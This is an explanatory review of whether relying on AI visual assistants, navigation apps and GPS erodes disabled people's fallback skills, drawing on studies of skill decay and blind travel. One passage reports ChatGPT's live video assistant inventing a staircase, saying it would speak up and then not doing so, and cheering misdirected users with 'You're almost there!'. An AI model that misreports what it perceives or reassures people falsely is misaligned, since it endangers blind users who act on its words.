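# Skill loss and single points of failure when AI assistants take over human abilities

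## How can relying on an assistant leave a person with less to fall back on?

Assistive technology is any device or program that helps a disabled person do something the disability makes hard. It includes white canes, hearing aids and software, and since 2023 it has also included general-purpose AI models that can describe a photograph or answer questions about a street scene. When these tools break, run out of power or lose their connection, their users need a fallback, which is any skill, device or person that can do the job instead. It is still unclear whether heavy use of an assistant weakens that fallback, and much of the relevant evidence comes from people without disabilities.

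A blind journalist's trip across Lagos shows what a fallback does. TechCabal's *Navigating Lagos without a white cane* describes how, one morning in December 2025, the journalist boarded a bus to the city and realized that the white cane was still at home. While on the bus, the journalist installed EyeGuide, a phone app that warns of obstacles and describes scenes, and used it for the rest of the day. The app identified banknotes and described an office correctly. But it could not tell when a road was safe to cross, so the journalist stood at the roadside for 13 minutes until someone offered help. It also could not find the entrance to a building, so the journalist phoned a colleague to come out. On the way home, it warned of an open space ahead, probably a hole or a drain, but did not give the depth, which a cane would have measured. A passer-by then led the journalist to a bus.

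More often, presumably, the traveler has the cane and loses the assistant. In *help needed with generation 1 RayBan glasses*, a July 2026 thread on a forum for blind users of Apple products, one user describes camera glasses that seemed to be charging in their case but turned out to have an empty battery. A traveler in that position can still find the curb and gutter with the cane and follow the route from memory. The Open University notes that wind, sun on the face and the sound of a cane tap also carry information about the surroundings. The traveler can ask strangers for help too, as Mark Riccobono of the National Federation of the Blind describes doing in the Miami Herald, though the passenger he asked about a gate assumed that he was lost. Phoning for help may not be possible, because navigation apps drain the phone's battery, as Blind Veterans UK's *Using tech to navigate the streets*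 warns. A flat phone would take away both the guide and the means of calling for help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main tool and its backup.

### What the assistants do

An AI visual assistant is an app or pair of glasses in which an AI model describes images or live video and answers questions about them. Disability World's *Assistive technology for blind people* (2026) dates the modern kind to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with the app Be My Eyes as a launch partner. The user takes a photo, hears a description and asks follow-up questions. If the answer isn't good enough, the user can tap once to video call a sighted volunteer. Be My Eyes (2026) counts more than 1 million blind or low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers. Apple's *Accessibility Features* describes a similar feature built into the iPhone, which lets the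 user press a button, ask what the camera sees and ask follow-up questions.

*AI opens new worlds for the blind* (Harrop, 2025) describes a blind man who asks his Ray-Ban Meta glasses where his dog is and hears that it is in the middle of the yard, chewing on a stick. The glasses leave his hands free because they take a picture on a voice command, but they reach the AI through an app on his phone, so the answer depends on the glasses, the Bluetooth link and the phone all working. In *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), Meta offers a free pair, with training, to every blind veteran in the United States. There are more than 130,000 of them, according to The Next Web's *Meta is giving free AI glasses to every blind veteran in America*.

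Similar tools exist for people with other disabilities. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are "Changing the Game" for Disabled People* (2026) describes glasses that show a deaf wearer live captions of a phone call, and a wristband that picks up faint muscle signals in the forearm so that a person with a spinal cord injury can click, scroll or control a video game. In May 2026, Apple announced automatic subtitles for videos (AppleVis, 2026).

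Describing a scene and detecting a step in front of the wearer require different sensors, and Disability World notes that credible makers of AI glasses tell users to keep their cane or guide dog. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI, the AI feature of Be My Eyes, often gives long answers instead of the detail the user wanted. Assistants do worse at guiding close physical work. In *Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), blind people used AI tools and product manuals to assemble, operate and troubleshoot household products. None finished independently, and they completed fewer than half of the steps correctly.

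Donald Overton, a blind Army veteran, told Meta that he no longer carries the backpack full of assistive devices he used to need. Carrying separate devices is a nuisance, but they rarely all fail at once. A pair of glasses that replaces them is a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it.

### Four routes to a weaker fallback

The route people usually have in mind is skill loss, the decline of an ability a person once had through lack of practice. This requires the tool to displace practice, and sometimes it plainly does. In Veronica With Four Eyes' *How I use my phone for orientation and mobility*, a cane user with low vision reports using her phone much more often than her cane for orientation and mobility, the trained skills by which blind people know where they are and travel safely. But she often uses the two together, and then she is still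 practicing with the cane.

Non-acquisition means never learning a skill because a tool already does the job. It can look the same as skill loss, since either way the person cannot do the task today. But someone who once read braille has some skill to recover, while someone who never learned it has to start from nothing, perhaps in middle age. The cause of non-acquisition is also harder to establish. A blind adult writing for the Southeast ADA Center, a US disability-law information service, does not read braille and, while typing, has AI glasses repeat facts and figures aloud. This writer cannot fall back on braille if the glasses fail, but the glasses may not have caused this, because many adults who go blind never learn braille for reasons unrelated to AI.

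A fallback can also weaken even if the user's own abilities don't change. Braille depends on transcribers and teachers, sign language on other signers, and a video call for help on someone to answer. If people turn to AI instead, this support may shrink for everyone, including those who never adopted the tool. Double Tap's *Meta AI In UK, Glide Experiences*, a podcast episode, covers the backlash after the Royal National Institute of Blind People, a British charity, stopped its free braille transcription of personal documents. Services like this can close for many reasons, including budgets, so the case illustrates such a decline but doesn't establish its cause. Support can also grow, as it has at Be My Eyes, which has 10 million volunteers.

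Finally, some devices, unlike a phone app or a pair of glasses, can physically damage the ability they assist. A cochlear implant is a surgically placed device that stimulates the hearing nerve, driven by a sound processor worn outside the head. Inserting it can destroy natural hearing that remained in that ear, and practice will not bring that hearing back. When the processor's battery dies, the wearer may therefore hear less than before the operation.

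### How fast unused skills fade

The best general estimate of how fast unused skills fade comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 comparisons from 457 reports. In these studies, people learned a physical skill, stopped using it and later took a test. Accuracy lost half of its gains from training after about 6.5 months without use, speed after about 13 months, and scores that combine the two after about 11 months. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed and combined scores.

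If cane travel behaves like the average task, precision would decline well before speed, which could be dangerous near a platform edge. But that assumption is uncertain. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier version of the same analysis, sorted real-world tasks into medical, military, sports, transport and miscellaneous, with no separate category for disability skills. Its definition of a procedural skill also required a movement as output, so it covers handling a cane but probably not lipreading (understanding speech by watching the speaker's face).

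Tatel found that accuracy declined faster on simple laboratory tasks than on complex real-world ones. The real-world tasks were also the more complex ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two properties. Occasional practice during the period without regular use protected accuracy but made no clear difference to speed. Tatel calls the question of which tasks decay most "relatively unresolved". On balance, the findings are mildly good news for cane users, whose skill is complex and who rarely give it up altogether.

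People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Tatel recounts an experiment from the early 1900s in which a researcher practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. In studies of this kind, relearning took much less time than the original learning, but the first attempts after the break fell short of the old standard. When someone needs a skill as a fallback, the first attempt matters most. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the quality of the early chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. A traveler whose glasses stop working halfway across a junction also has no chance to practice first.

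### The hardest cases and the least practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people tend to need a disused skill when the work is hardest. She was writing about operators in automated industrial plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. One of those tasks is taking over when the system fails. By then, an operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become inexperienced at running it. The takeover also requires more skill than normal operation, because it usually means that something has gone wrong.

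The Lagos journey closely fits the first part of this. The app handled banknotes, labels and furniture, but its user still had to manage the road crossing and the drain.

Bainbridge also distinguished skill from knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information. Anthony Corona, a blind podcaster, describes something similar in *Stop looking at the map… Start looking through the camera*. After midnight in Austin, Texas, he called Aira, a paid service whose trained human agents see through the customer's camera, for help with a walk he had already made several times that week. The agent's map was wrong, and the party circled and backtracked for nearly ten minutes. Corona then asked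 the agent to ignore the map and describe what the camera showed. Once they had a confirmed landmark, they reached the hotel in under three minutes. The failure was not an AI's, and Corona still had his travel skills, but he had to work out again where he was.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", so that people know when to step in. AI descriptions often fail without any obvious sign. In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, Lachi, a legally blind recording artist, asks her glasses for her gate at an airport where the board lists several flights to New York. The glasses pick one without mentioning the others, and by luck it is hers. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She was describing non-acquisition four decades before anyone could buy AI glasses.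 She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Ironies of Automation* makes an argument supported by some studies, but it does not measure how much skill anyone lost. The comparison with disabled users is also imperfect, because a plant operator's employer can schedule simulator sessions. A blind person who buys AI glasses faces the same risk of losing skills but has no employer to arrange practice.

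### What would show that a tool caused a loss

Suppose a survey finds that blind people who use an AI assistant heavily have more trouble traveling without it than other blind people do. Skill loss could explain this, but so could a selection effect, in which people who already found travel hard were more likely to take up the tool.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Of 200 blind adults, half are strong cane travelers who score 80 on a test route, and half are weak ones who score 50. A new app changes nobody's ability, but 80 of the weak travelers become heavy users, compared with only 20 of the strong ones.

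| Group | Strong travelers (score 80) | Weak travelers (score 50) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20 | 80 | 56 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 20 | 74 |

The heavy users trail by 18 points even though none of them has lost any skill. Selection can also hide a real loss. If 80 of the strong travelers and 20 of the weak ones had taken up the app, and each user had lost five points through lack of practice, the users would average 69 and everyone else 56, so the app would appear to improve skill.

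A convincing study therefore needs an unaided test, which measures what a person can do without the tool. It needs the same test from before the person began using the tool, which in the example would have shown that the 18-point gap already existed. It also needs a comparison group, ideally assigned at random, because many eye conditions get worse. A person whose sight is failing may rely on the app more and travel less well each year without either change causing the other. Finally, the study needs to run for months, because the half-lives are 6.5 to 13 months. An afternoon in a laboratory can show that people stumble when the tool is removed, but it can show very little about decay.

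*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill survives disuse, partly because of faults in design and measurement. In one of Tatel's examples, a test that averages ten attempts mixes what people retained with what they relearned during the test. In another, a test that records only speed misses the decline in a person who walks as fast as before but hits more obstacles. Both faults can make decay look smaller than it is.

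Studying whether people never learn a skill because they rely on a tool requires a different design, since there is no earlier skill to measure. Researchers would have to follow learners who start with the tool and similar learners who start without it, and compare how many in each group learn the skill. That takes years, and it would be hard to defend withholding a useful aid from a blind child for the sake of a comparison.

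### When there was no skill to lose

Relying on an assistant leaves a person with less to fall back on only if they could once do the task some other way or would have learned to, and often neither is true. Noah Currier, a Marine Corps veteran with quadriplegia, told Meta that he probably had fewer photos on his phone than anybody else in the world, because his hands don't work. With voice-controlled glasses, he took a picture of his baby. If the glasses break, he is back where he started, and it would be odd to call that losing a skill. In *How Far I'll Go* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 14 people with visual impairments in South Korea imagined life with a future conversational AI. They pictured new places and new pursuits, and also worried about relying on it too much. These are hopes and fears, not outcomes, but the hopes were largely about doing things they did not already do.

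The older methods were never fail-safe either. A blind contributor to AppleVis, answering sceptics of a new mobility device, points out that canes miss things, guide dogs make mistakes and sighted guides misjudge. Lachi questions whether doing without help is the right standard, because to her "interdependence is independence." She still needed her cane and her own spatial awareness when using the glasses, which also needed Wi-Fi that airports and subways may not have. She often got to her gate faster by asking people.

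These are strong objections to any claim that reliance is harmful in itself, but they don't fully remove the worry, because a fallback has to be adequate to the situation a person is in. A cane user who used to stay within a few familiar streets, and now crosses a city because an assistant makes it possible, may have lost no skill. But if the assistant fails on the far side of town, they have to navigate streets they have never learned, using cane technique that was enough at home.

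## Does satellite navigation weaken people's ability to find their way?

Satellite navigation is the best available precedent for an assistant that takes over a mental skill, because huge numbers of people have used it for well over a decade. Most call it GPS, after the Global Positioning System, a network of satellites whose signals a phone or car uses to calculate its position. Nearly all the research is on sighted people. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it, but it is much less certain that years of guidance make them worse at learning new places on their own.

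### Two ways to remember a route

Someone walking through an unfamiliar town without help can learn it in two ways. One is to notice where the landmarks lie in relation to each other and build a mental map, which the person can use to work out a detour or a shortcut. The other is to learn a chain of responses to cues, such as turning left at the bank and right at the church. This takes less thought and works well on a daily commute, but it is rigid and can fail when a road is closed.

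The two methods depend on different parts of the brain, according to the research that Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) summarize in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. Mental maps require the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events. Learning by cue and response requires the caudate nucleus, which also handles habits such as riding a bicycle. In lesion studies, many of them on rats, damage to either region impaired the kind of learning that depends on it but not the other kind.

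A driver who follows an instruction to turn right at the next intersection is responding to a cue, and does not need to notice landmarks or keep track of where the car is. On this account, GPS exercises the habit system but not the mapping system, so a heavy user may come to rely on cues even when navigating without GPS. The two systems may also compete. Animals with a damaged hippocampus sometimes get better at cue-and-response learning, and Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that constant use of the habit system could inhibit the mapping system.

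Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, list several simpler explanations, including that people divide their attention between the screen and the street, that spoken directions stop drivers from noticing things in plain view, and that a small mobile map leaves them knowing only fragments of the area. These would explain why people learn little while the device is on, but they don't by themselves predict any deficit once it is off. The mechanism remains unsettled, and Fabrikant (2024) calls it an open research question when introducing *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators' Spatial Learning Ability?*, a study of 24 experienced taxi drivers.

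### Learning less about one route

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes the best-known experiment on this question, by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues. Sixty-six people walked to six places in a city, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and the other 21 walked each route with a researcher before trying it alone. The GPS group stopped more often than the map group, walked farther and more slowly, and drew poorer sketches of the routes afterwards. The group guided by a researcher did best, which is unsurprising given their head start. Some of the GPS group's trouble may have come from the phones of 2008, which were unfamiliar and often had screens too small to show both the walker and the destination.

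Wang and Worboys (2016), in *Pedestrian Navigation Aids, Spatial Knowledge and Walkability*, used a similar design in London's West End with random assignment, but tested only eight people. Three used Google Maps, three used the maps on street signs, and two first walked the area with an experimenter. Those two took a shortcut that the others missed and drew the most complete and accurate maps. The Google Maps users drew the fewest buildings but reproduced the street network better than the people who used signs, perhaps because they had zoomed out on the phone. Wang and Worboys ran no significance tests on groups this small, so the result is only an illustration.

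Laboratory studies mostly find that people learn less about their surroundings when they use navigation aids. Topete and colleagues describe a simulated driving task in which spoken turn-by-turn directions made people worse at recognizing scenes and slower when they tried to repeat the route. In other experiments, people who explored a virtual environment with a GPS-like aid remembered fewer landmarks and were worse at pointing to ones they could not see. The effect may depend on who plans the route. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding Behavior*, people whose tool displayed a route simply followed it, and they recognized fewer scenes afterwards than people who had a paper map with no route marked.

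The form of the directions matters too. *Navigating by Design* (Liu, Zhang and Sun, 2025) randomly assigned students to on-screen directions, spoken directions or both, and 75 completed the experiment. They drove a route of about 8 kilometers through a simulated city twice with guidance, then once without. Students who heard spoken directions did better at the nine intersections where they had to turn, and at remembering the order of what they had passed. Speech may have helped by leaving their eyes free, which would not help blind travelers, who need their ears for the street. Every group learned the route with guidance, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have learned without it.

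None of this is skill loss. A person who follows GPS to a restaurant and cannot find the way back has failed to learn one route, and might learn the next one easily with the phone switched off. This is still a problem if the phone's battery dies before the trip back. A general loss of skill would be more serious, because the person would be worse at learning any new place, with or without a device. To detect it, researchers need to test people without navigation aids in a place that is new to all of them.

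### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 60 adults aged 19 to 35 and kept 50 of them, all of whom drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They used detailed interviews to estimate how many hours each person had ever spent using GPS. The participants then learned their way around two virtual mazes without guidance.

In the first maze, 12 paths led outward from a central platform, surrounded by a landscape with pyramids, a pond and mountains. Participants saw the paths in neighboring pairs and learned which path in each pair contained an object. They could form a mental map, remembering that the object was a bit to the right of the pyramids, or they could remember to go left whenever they saw the pyramids. The experimenters then paired the paths differently without moving the objects. A path that had been on the left of its pair might now be on the right, so going left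 at the pyramids would lead to the wrong place, while a mental map would still work. Each person attempted the new pairs twice.

The second maze had eight paths. Participants first collected objects from four open paths while barriers blocked the rest. The barriers then disappeared, and participants had to collect the remaining objects without revisiting a path. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it, so that the researchers could score their strategy and count the landmarks they had noticed or used.

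People who had used GPS more did slightly worse on five of the 11 measures. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so GPS use accounts for roughly 4 to 7% of the variation in those scores. Heavy users showed no sign of taking longer to learn either maze.

Dahmani and Bohbot invited all the participants back about three years later, but only 13 returned. The researchers had not planned a follow-up, and many participants were students who had since moved away. The table compares the two parts of the study. The right-hand column shows how the change in each person's score relates to their hours of GPS use since the first test, after adjusting for their first score and earlier GPS use.

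| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, first attempt | −0.22 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| New pairs, second attempt | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| Map drawing | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Strategy score | −0.20 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 | −0.57 (not significant) |

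Map drawing and the number of landmarks used gave similar results both times, but the new pairs did not. Lifetime GPS use was related to the first attempt but not the second, and GPS use since the first test was related to the second but not the first. This may be because the second attempt also measures whether people learn from their mistakes on the first. But with 13 people, chance is an equally good explanation, and the confidence interval around the most striking correlation, −0.68, runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. They warn against strong conclusions because "spurious correlations are possible".

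The result could also be a selection effect, with poor navigators using GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out with a questionnaire on which people rated their own sense of direction. If people were using GPS to compensate for a weakness, heavier users should have rated themselves lower, but the correlation between self-ratings and lifetime GPS use was only 0.07. Heavier use over the three years was also not linked to a fall in self-ratings. Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use probably caused the decline.

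This check depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and the participants mostly did not. In the first maze, people with higher self-ratings learned faster but made more mistakes on the new pairs. In the second, self-ratings were unrelated to performance. So a person could use GPS often because they often get lost, and still report a decent sense of direction. For the 13 who returned, the interval around the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with almost any correlation.

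Unlike most studies, the retest includes an earlier unaided test of the same people. But they were already using GPS at the time of that test, all of them continued to use it, and nobody assigned them to use it more or less. The study gives a reason to suspect skill loss but is too small to establish it.

### What the larger studies found

In *GPS Use and Navigation Ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more had poorer knowledge of their environment and a poorer sense of direction. Hedrih (2024) describes these associations as very weak in an article on the analysis, *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*. GPS use was not significantly related to wayfinding, or getting from one place to another. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies at high risk of bias.

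Neither of the two negative results clearly shows a general loss. The studies of environmental knowledge had people learn a particular place, so they may only show again that guided travelers learn less about where they have been. Sense of direction was measured with questionnaires, and people who doubt their own abilities have an obvious reason to use GPS. Miola and colleagues think the influence may run in both directions. The wayfinding result is also hard to interpret, because some of the studies compared people who were using GPS at the time with people who were navigating another way, so they didn't test how well GPS users navigate unaided. Almost all of the studies measured people only once. Hedrih mentions one that followed people for three months and one that followed them for three years, presumably the Montreal retest.

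A much larger unaided test found no significant relation between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people in the United States played Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that predicts how well people find their way in real cities. Players study a map, close it and steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. The researchers measured how far each person traveled and adjusted for their skill at handling the boat. They measured reliance on GPS with almost the same questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot.

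This result deserves more weight than the retest of 13 drivers, but it doesn't fully contradict it. Sea Hero Quest gives players a map at the start, so they never have to build a mental map from what they see along the way, which is the ability that turn-by-turn directions are supposed to leave unused. Yavuz and colleagues also suggest that the two tasks may draw on different abilities.

Topete and colleagues came closer to testing that ability. They had 61 people follow set routes around a virtual campus, then point toward buildings they could not see and place them on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse, with a correlation of −0.34. But poor navigators have good reason to feel dependent, and how often people said they used turn-by-turn directions was not significantly related to their scores. Their article also describes a 2019 study by Ishikawa, in which people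 who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently, even after he controlled for their spatial aptitude and self-rated sense of direction. That is better evidence for a lasting effect, although his wayfinding test had only three trials.

Self-ratings can suggest a decline in people's orientation that tests do not find. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 people aged 65 or over. More frequent GPS users rated their own orientation as worse, but they scored no worse on tests of orientation and memory.

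These studies provide even less evidence about people who never learn to find their way in the first place. Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS may do more harm to people who adopt it before or while they learn to drive than to people who adopt it later. This is a reasonable guess, since early adopters may never have had to build a mental map of a city, but Topete and colleagues had no data to test it.

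### Does GPS shrink the hippocampus?

The data do not show that people with worse maze scores had a smaller hippocampus, because Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan anyone's brain. They suggest that neglecting one's own navigation may affect the integrity of the hippocampus, citing earlier studies in which people who used mental maps had more gray matter there. Those studies did not measure GPS use, and people with more gray matter in the hippocampus may find mental maps easier to use.

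They also cite an experiment from the neuroscientist Hugo Spiers's group, in which people moved through a film simulation of a place. The hippocampus was less active when they were told where to turn than when they chose for themselves. This supports the idea that people don't use the brain's mapping system when they follow directions, but it doesn't show that the hippocampus shrinks as a result.

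*Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans* (2025) compared a group trained in navigation with a group trained in verbal memory and a group that watched videos. The volume of the hippocampus did not change significantly in any of them. If the hippocampus changed size easily with use, navigation training should have enlarged it, so this result makes the popular claim that GPS shrinks the hippocampus harder to believe. It doesn't prove that GPS is harmless to the brain, because years without practice could have effects that a course of training does not.

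### How people use it

One objection is that "GPS use" covers too many different things. Topete and colleagues asked 249 people about four of them: following turn-by-turn directions, looking over a route before leaving, checking time and traffic, and finding a stop such as a gas station. The most common was checking time and traffic, which a mental map can't provide. People, including those with a poor sense of direction, also said they used GPS less in places they knew better. Those who rated their sense of direction lower used turn-by-turn directions more, and this was the strongest link among the four uses (−0.46). Looking over the route beforehand, which is much like studying a paper map, had no significant link with self-rated sense of direction.

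Some evidence suggests that certain uses of GPS may even help people find their way. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map test of their knowledge of an environment, but also reported depending more on GPS. Yavuz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who engaged actively with a navigation device later navigated better than people who followed it passively. Designers have tried to build on this with displays that teach the route.

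The reply is plausible, but much of the evidence for it has the same weakness as the evidence for harm, because people who already navigate well may prefer to look at the whole route, while people who get lost easily may prefer to be told each turn. And when Topete and colleagues gave people an actual navigation test, none of the four uses was significantly related to the results.

GPS may also change how much people travel. In Morrissey and colleagues' study, GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for non-users. Among people with poor wayfinding ability, those who used GPS also drove more. People who drive a lot have more reason to use GPS, so GPS may not be the cause of the extra driving. If it is, some older drivers are making trips they would otherwise have given up.

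When GPS fails, people may need knowledge that the device never provided. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. In parts of northern Canada, the most direct route on a GPS screen is rarely the best one, because it ignores whether the ground is safe to cross. A traveler there who has relied too heavily on the device may be in mortal danger when it breaks down.

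## Do blind travellers who use navigation apps and AI lose cane and orientation skills?

Nobody seems to know yet. A limited search of PubMed and computing preprints found no study that tested blind people's cane technique or route learning before they started using an electronic aid and again, without the aid, months later. Specialist journals for mobility instructors may contain one. Findings on sighted GPS users don't answer the question, because blind people following spoken directions also need the skill of finding the curb, which sighted people can see. Research on blind travelers does show which parts of a journey the new tools take over, and therefore which skills might go unpracticed.

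### What a cane user learns to do

The standard cane technique dates from 1944. *Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility* describes the user holding the cane at the middle of the body and swinging the tip in an arc as wide as the shoulders, in time with the feet. When the left foot moves forward, the tip moves to the right, where the right foot will land next. According to *Technology-assisted white cane*, the user can find steps, curbs and drop-offs within about 1.2 meters. *Tom Pouce III, an Electronic White Cane for Blind People* gives 1.08 meters a second as the standard walking speed, which leaves the user roughly one second of warning.

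Users also learn about the ground surface from the cane. In *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Dutch orientation and mobility instructors, who explained that a rolling ball tip reveals changes of texture, loose tiles and holes, while a tapping tip makes sounds that echo off nearby objects. But *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) notes that a cane detects nothing above the waist.

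The Dutch instructors teach clients to orient themselves by noticing a cue, interpreting it, acting on it and anticipating the next one. One described a route that follows the wall as far as the foliage, turns right, follows the bend until the cane touches an electricity box, then turns left to cross the street. Temperature and sound can also be cues. In *Experience of Multisensory Environments in Public Space among People with Visual Impairment*, one person explains that cold air in a warm building, together with traffic noise, may mean an open door to the street. Others use the position of the sun or the direction of the wind to tell which way they are going. The instructors disagreed about how far to trust such cues. Some teach clients to combine all the senses, while others teach mainly touch because a wall is always there, unlike the smell of a bakery.

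Cane and orientation skills can fail too. For *Positive feedback*, a master's thesis at OCAD University, Pivar (2026) collected long first-person accounts from five blind or low-vision people. One walked into a scaffold beam around the corner from home and fell. The same person said construction noise can make even a familiar street stop making sense.

Instructors commonly teach blind travelers a route as a sequence of landmarks and actions. This complicates comparison with sighted drivers, because Dahmani and Bohbot worry about the loss of mental maps, not of learned responses to cues. When an app announces each turn, blind travelers may stop practicing one part of the sequence, anticipating what comes next.

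### What apps and AI assistants supply instead

A GPS app supplies a route, street names and distances. It does not detect obstacles, and *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of 108 studies, notes that the designers of early satellite aids meant them to complement the cane. GPS is also too imprecise for the end of a walk. In *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 13 of 15 blind and low-vision interviewees had trouble finding the right entrance after the app announced their arrival. One described standing among 20 shops without knowing which was her destination. In *StreetNav* (2023), people who used BlindSquare, an app that gives the straight-line direction to the destination, walked about 2.1 times the shortest distance.

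An AI visual assistant can read the shop signs, but its answers come late. Zhao and colleagues found that the median delay between the end of a user's question and the start of the spoken answer was 2.3 seconds for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot with live video, and 7.4 seconds for Be My AI, which works from photos. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 7.6 seconds for Doubao and 13.9 seconds for Be My AI. At the walking speed above, a person covers 2.5 meters in 2.3 seconds, about twice the reach of a cane. The directions were also often wrong. Doubao's matched the best path 64.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Be My AI and 80.1% for an assistant the researchers had built for blind users.

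| What the traveler needs | Cane and orientation skills | GPS app | AI visual assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, curbs and holes | Yes, about a second ahead | No | Too slow to rely on |
| Obstacles above the waist | No | No | Sometimes |
| Direction of travel | Yes, from sun, wind and traffic | Yes, roughly | Often wrong |
| The next landmark on a known route | Yes, from memory | Some streets and places | Yes, if the camera can see it |
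| A route to somewhere new | Only with preparation or help | Yes | Partly |
| Signs and doors | Doors by touch, printed signs rarely | No | Yes |

The tools therefore overlap much more with orientation than with the cane. *Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles* tested a handheld electronic sensor in place of the cane. Users avoided large and high obstacles but did not reliably detect steps, curbs and holes. The paper recommends attaching the sensor to a white cane. Some of the people surveyed in *User-Centered Insights into Assistive Navigation Technologies for Individuals with Visual Impairment* (2025) dislike that idea too, because the electronics might malfunction and spoil a dependable tool, or vibrate and mask what the hand feels through the cane.

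AI assistants also tell blind travellers little about the area around their route. A blind user quoted in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) complains that a live camera assistant offers "the line between point and point, and hardly the area".

### Eight people and ChatGPT's live video

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest look at how blind people combine such an assistant with their own skills. Six blind people and two with low vision tried the feature, which lets users point a phone at a scene and talk about it. OpenAI had released it in December 2024. Four of the nine tasks involved objects, such as telling two spice bottles apart. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, searched for the stairs or elevator, asked about the design of an atrium, tried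 to reach a sheltered bench outdoors and worked out how to describe their location to a driver. Each session lasted two hours, with two researchers alongside.

ChatGPT did well with things that stayed still, such as picking out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, but its directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It reported a nonexistent staircase behind one woman. It also placed an elevator behind a wooden door and, when questioned, said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It said it would speak up when something came into view but didn't, so one participant asked 18 times whether it could see the umbrella. Outdoors, it told someone to turn around after they had already done so.

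ChatGPT's encouraging tone made these errors more dangerous. People it had misdirected heard phrases such as "You're almost there!", and one participant worried about a user hearing that when about to step off an edge. The app showed a warning against using live video for navigation, but it disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it.

Participants used the assistant to supplement their travel skills. In hallways, those with canes seldom asked about obstacles the cane would find, and asked about elevators and signs instead. A woman with some sight could not make out the glass doors of a building, so she listened for people coming in and walked toward the bright area that ChatGPT described. One man said that such aids are "never going to replace good old-fashioned human mobility skills". Users of Be My AI said much the same in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025).

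This is good evidence of how people treat an assistant at first, but two hours is too short to show whether they would still check it after a year. They also had little choice but to check it, because the directions were so poor. A more accurate assistant would be safer on most trips but would give its users fewer reasons to keep practicing.

### What researchers have measured

Trials of electronic aids usually compare the cane alone with the cane plus a device over a short period. In *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* (Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), 29 blind students in India walked an indoor and an outdoor route with the cane alone and with the cane plus glasses that announced obstacles. With the glasses, average collisions fell from 4.3 to 2.0 indoors and from 1.6 to 0.6 outdoors, though the walks took 8 to 11% longer. One author works for a company that appears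 to make the glasses. The students seem to have walked the indoor route with the cane alone first, so knowing the way may partly explain their improvement there. A separate yes-or-no measure of hitting obstacles rose outdoors from 0.1 to 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in collisions. To detect skill loss, the researchers would have needed to test the students with the cane alone again after months of wearing the glasses.

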